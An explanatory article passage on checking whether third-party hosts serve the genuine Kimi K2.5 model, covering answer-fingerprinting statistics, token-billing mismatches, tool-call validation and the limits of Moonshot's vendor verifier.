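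score = sum over all answers of log[(n + 0.1) ÷ (N + 0.1V)]

Here *n* is how often the model had given that answer, *N* is how often it had answered the question, and *V* is one more than the number of different answers from all models. Suppose one model had answered "heron" 6 out of 8 times, another had answered it 0 out of 8 times, and *V* was 20. The fractions would be 6.1 ÷ 10 = 0.61 and 0.1 ÷ 10 = 0.01, so another "heron" answer would be strong evidence for the first model. Over 40 answers, the method picked the exact model 92.5% of the time.

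Of the 96 services, 92 matched the model they advertised. One of the four exceptions was a K2.5 service whose answers looked most like those of the older K2. It returned no reasoning, while the other K2.5 services returned reasoning on every call. When Parikh turned reasoning off at the others, three gave usable answers, and those also looked like K2's.

The host was most likely running K2.5 in Instant mode, but the test couldn't rule out that it was serving K2 under the wrong name. Either way, a customer who relied on K2.5's default settings got answers without the reasoning step.

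The same service billed 19 more input tokens than other K2.5 hosts for an identical message. The difference fell to one token when Parikh supplied a system prompt. The service had therefore probably been adding its own, even though Moonshot had removed the default prompt from K2.5's template.

The prompt that reaches the model often differs between hosts. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared the number of tokens billed with the number that each model's official template should produce. They found a mismatch at 44% of 75 open-weight services on OpenRouter. A mismatch doesn't necessarily make answers worse, but it means customers can't assume that the model receives only what they sent.

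Parikh's method identifies a model but doesn't measure how well it works. A host with a broken image system could pass, since the questions contain no images. OpenRouter's *Provider Variance* describes a test closer to customers' needs. Since August 2025, the company has checked that every tool call has valid JSON, names a tool included in the request and has correctly formatted inputs. For K2.5, it offered a routing mode called Exacto that favored hosts with accurate tool calls. These checks use real traffic, but a call can pass them and still be the wrong one for the task.

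Price is not a reliable substitute for such tests. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) covers hosted open-weight models in late 2025, before K2.5 was released. Hosts' list prices varied less than their speed, context limits and error handling. The researchers work for a company that routes requests between hosts, and they did not establish whether the hosts' answers were equally good.

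There is no comparable test result for K2.5 on Amazon Bedrock. Moonshot's 2025 tables don't include Amazon, and individual complaints, such as the April report of replies made up of exclamation marks, don't show how often the service failed.

### Testing K2.5 without the official API

Moonshot had a commercial interest in these comparisons. Its *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) promoted the official API as much better for tool calls, and Moonshot's benchmarking guide still warns of "noticeable accuracy drift" at some other companies. The F1 score also treats every decision by the official API as correct, so a host would lose points for skipping a pointless search that the official API made.

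That is still a sensible way to check whether a host reproduces Moonshot's service, but it is less suitable for finding the best host. Moonshot reduced the problem by publishing the code and half of the tool-call requests, so hosts could examine the method and repeat part of the test.

Publishing the requests also makes cheating easier. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a dishonest host could recognize special test requests and send only those to the genuine model. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, raise the same concern about benchmarks. There is no evidence that a K2.5 host did this. Even without cheating, a host could raise its score by fixing only the faults that the published requests reveal.

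KVV's SWE-Bench part would be useful because it tests a whole coding task, but Moonshot hasn't published it. It needs a sandbox, a closed environment for running code, that outsiders don't have. They can run other versions of SWE-Bench, although Fireworks notes that Moonshot's custom setup accounts for part of the difference in scores.

The official API has not provided new K2.5 responses since August 31, so comparing a host's tool calls with the official ones requires saved responses. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* includes 2,000 requests with Moonshot's original responses and works without the official service, but it covers only K2 Thinking. Using those responses to grade K2.5 would mix differences between hosts with differences between the two models.

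A customer can still compare K2.5 hosts with one another. Artificial Analysis listed Amazon Bedrock, DeepInfra, Microsoft Azure, Novita and SiliconFlow as hosts in late November 2026. If four of them give similar results on the customer's own tasks and one does much worse, that host probably has a fault. The comparison won't reveal a fault that all five share, so a careful tester would also run Moonshot's original weights on a rented server.
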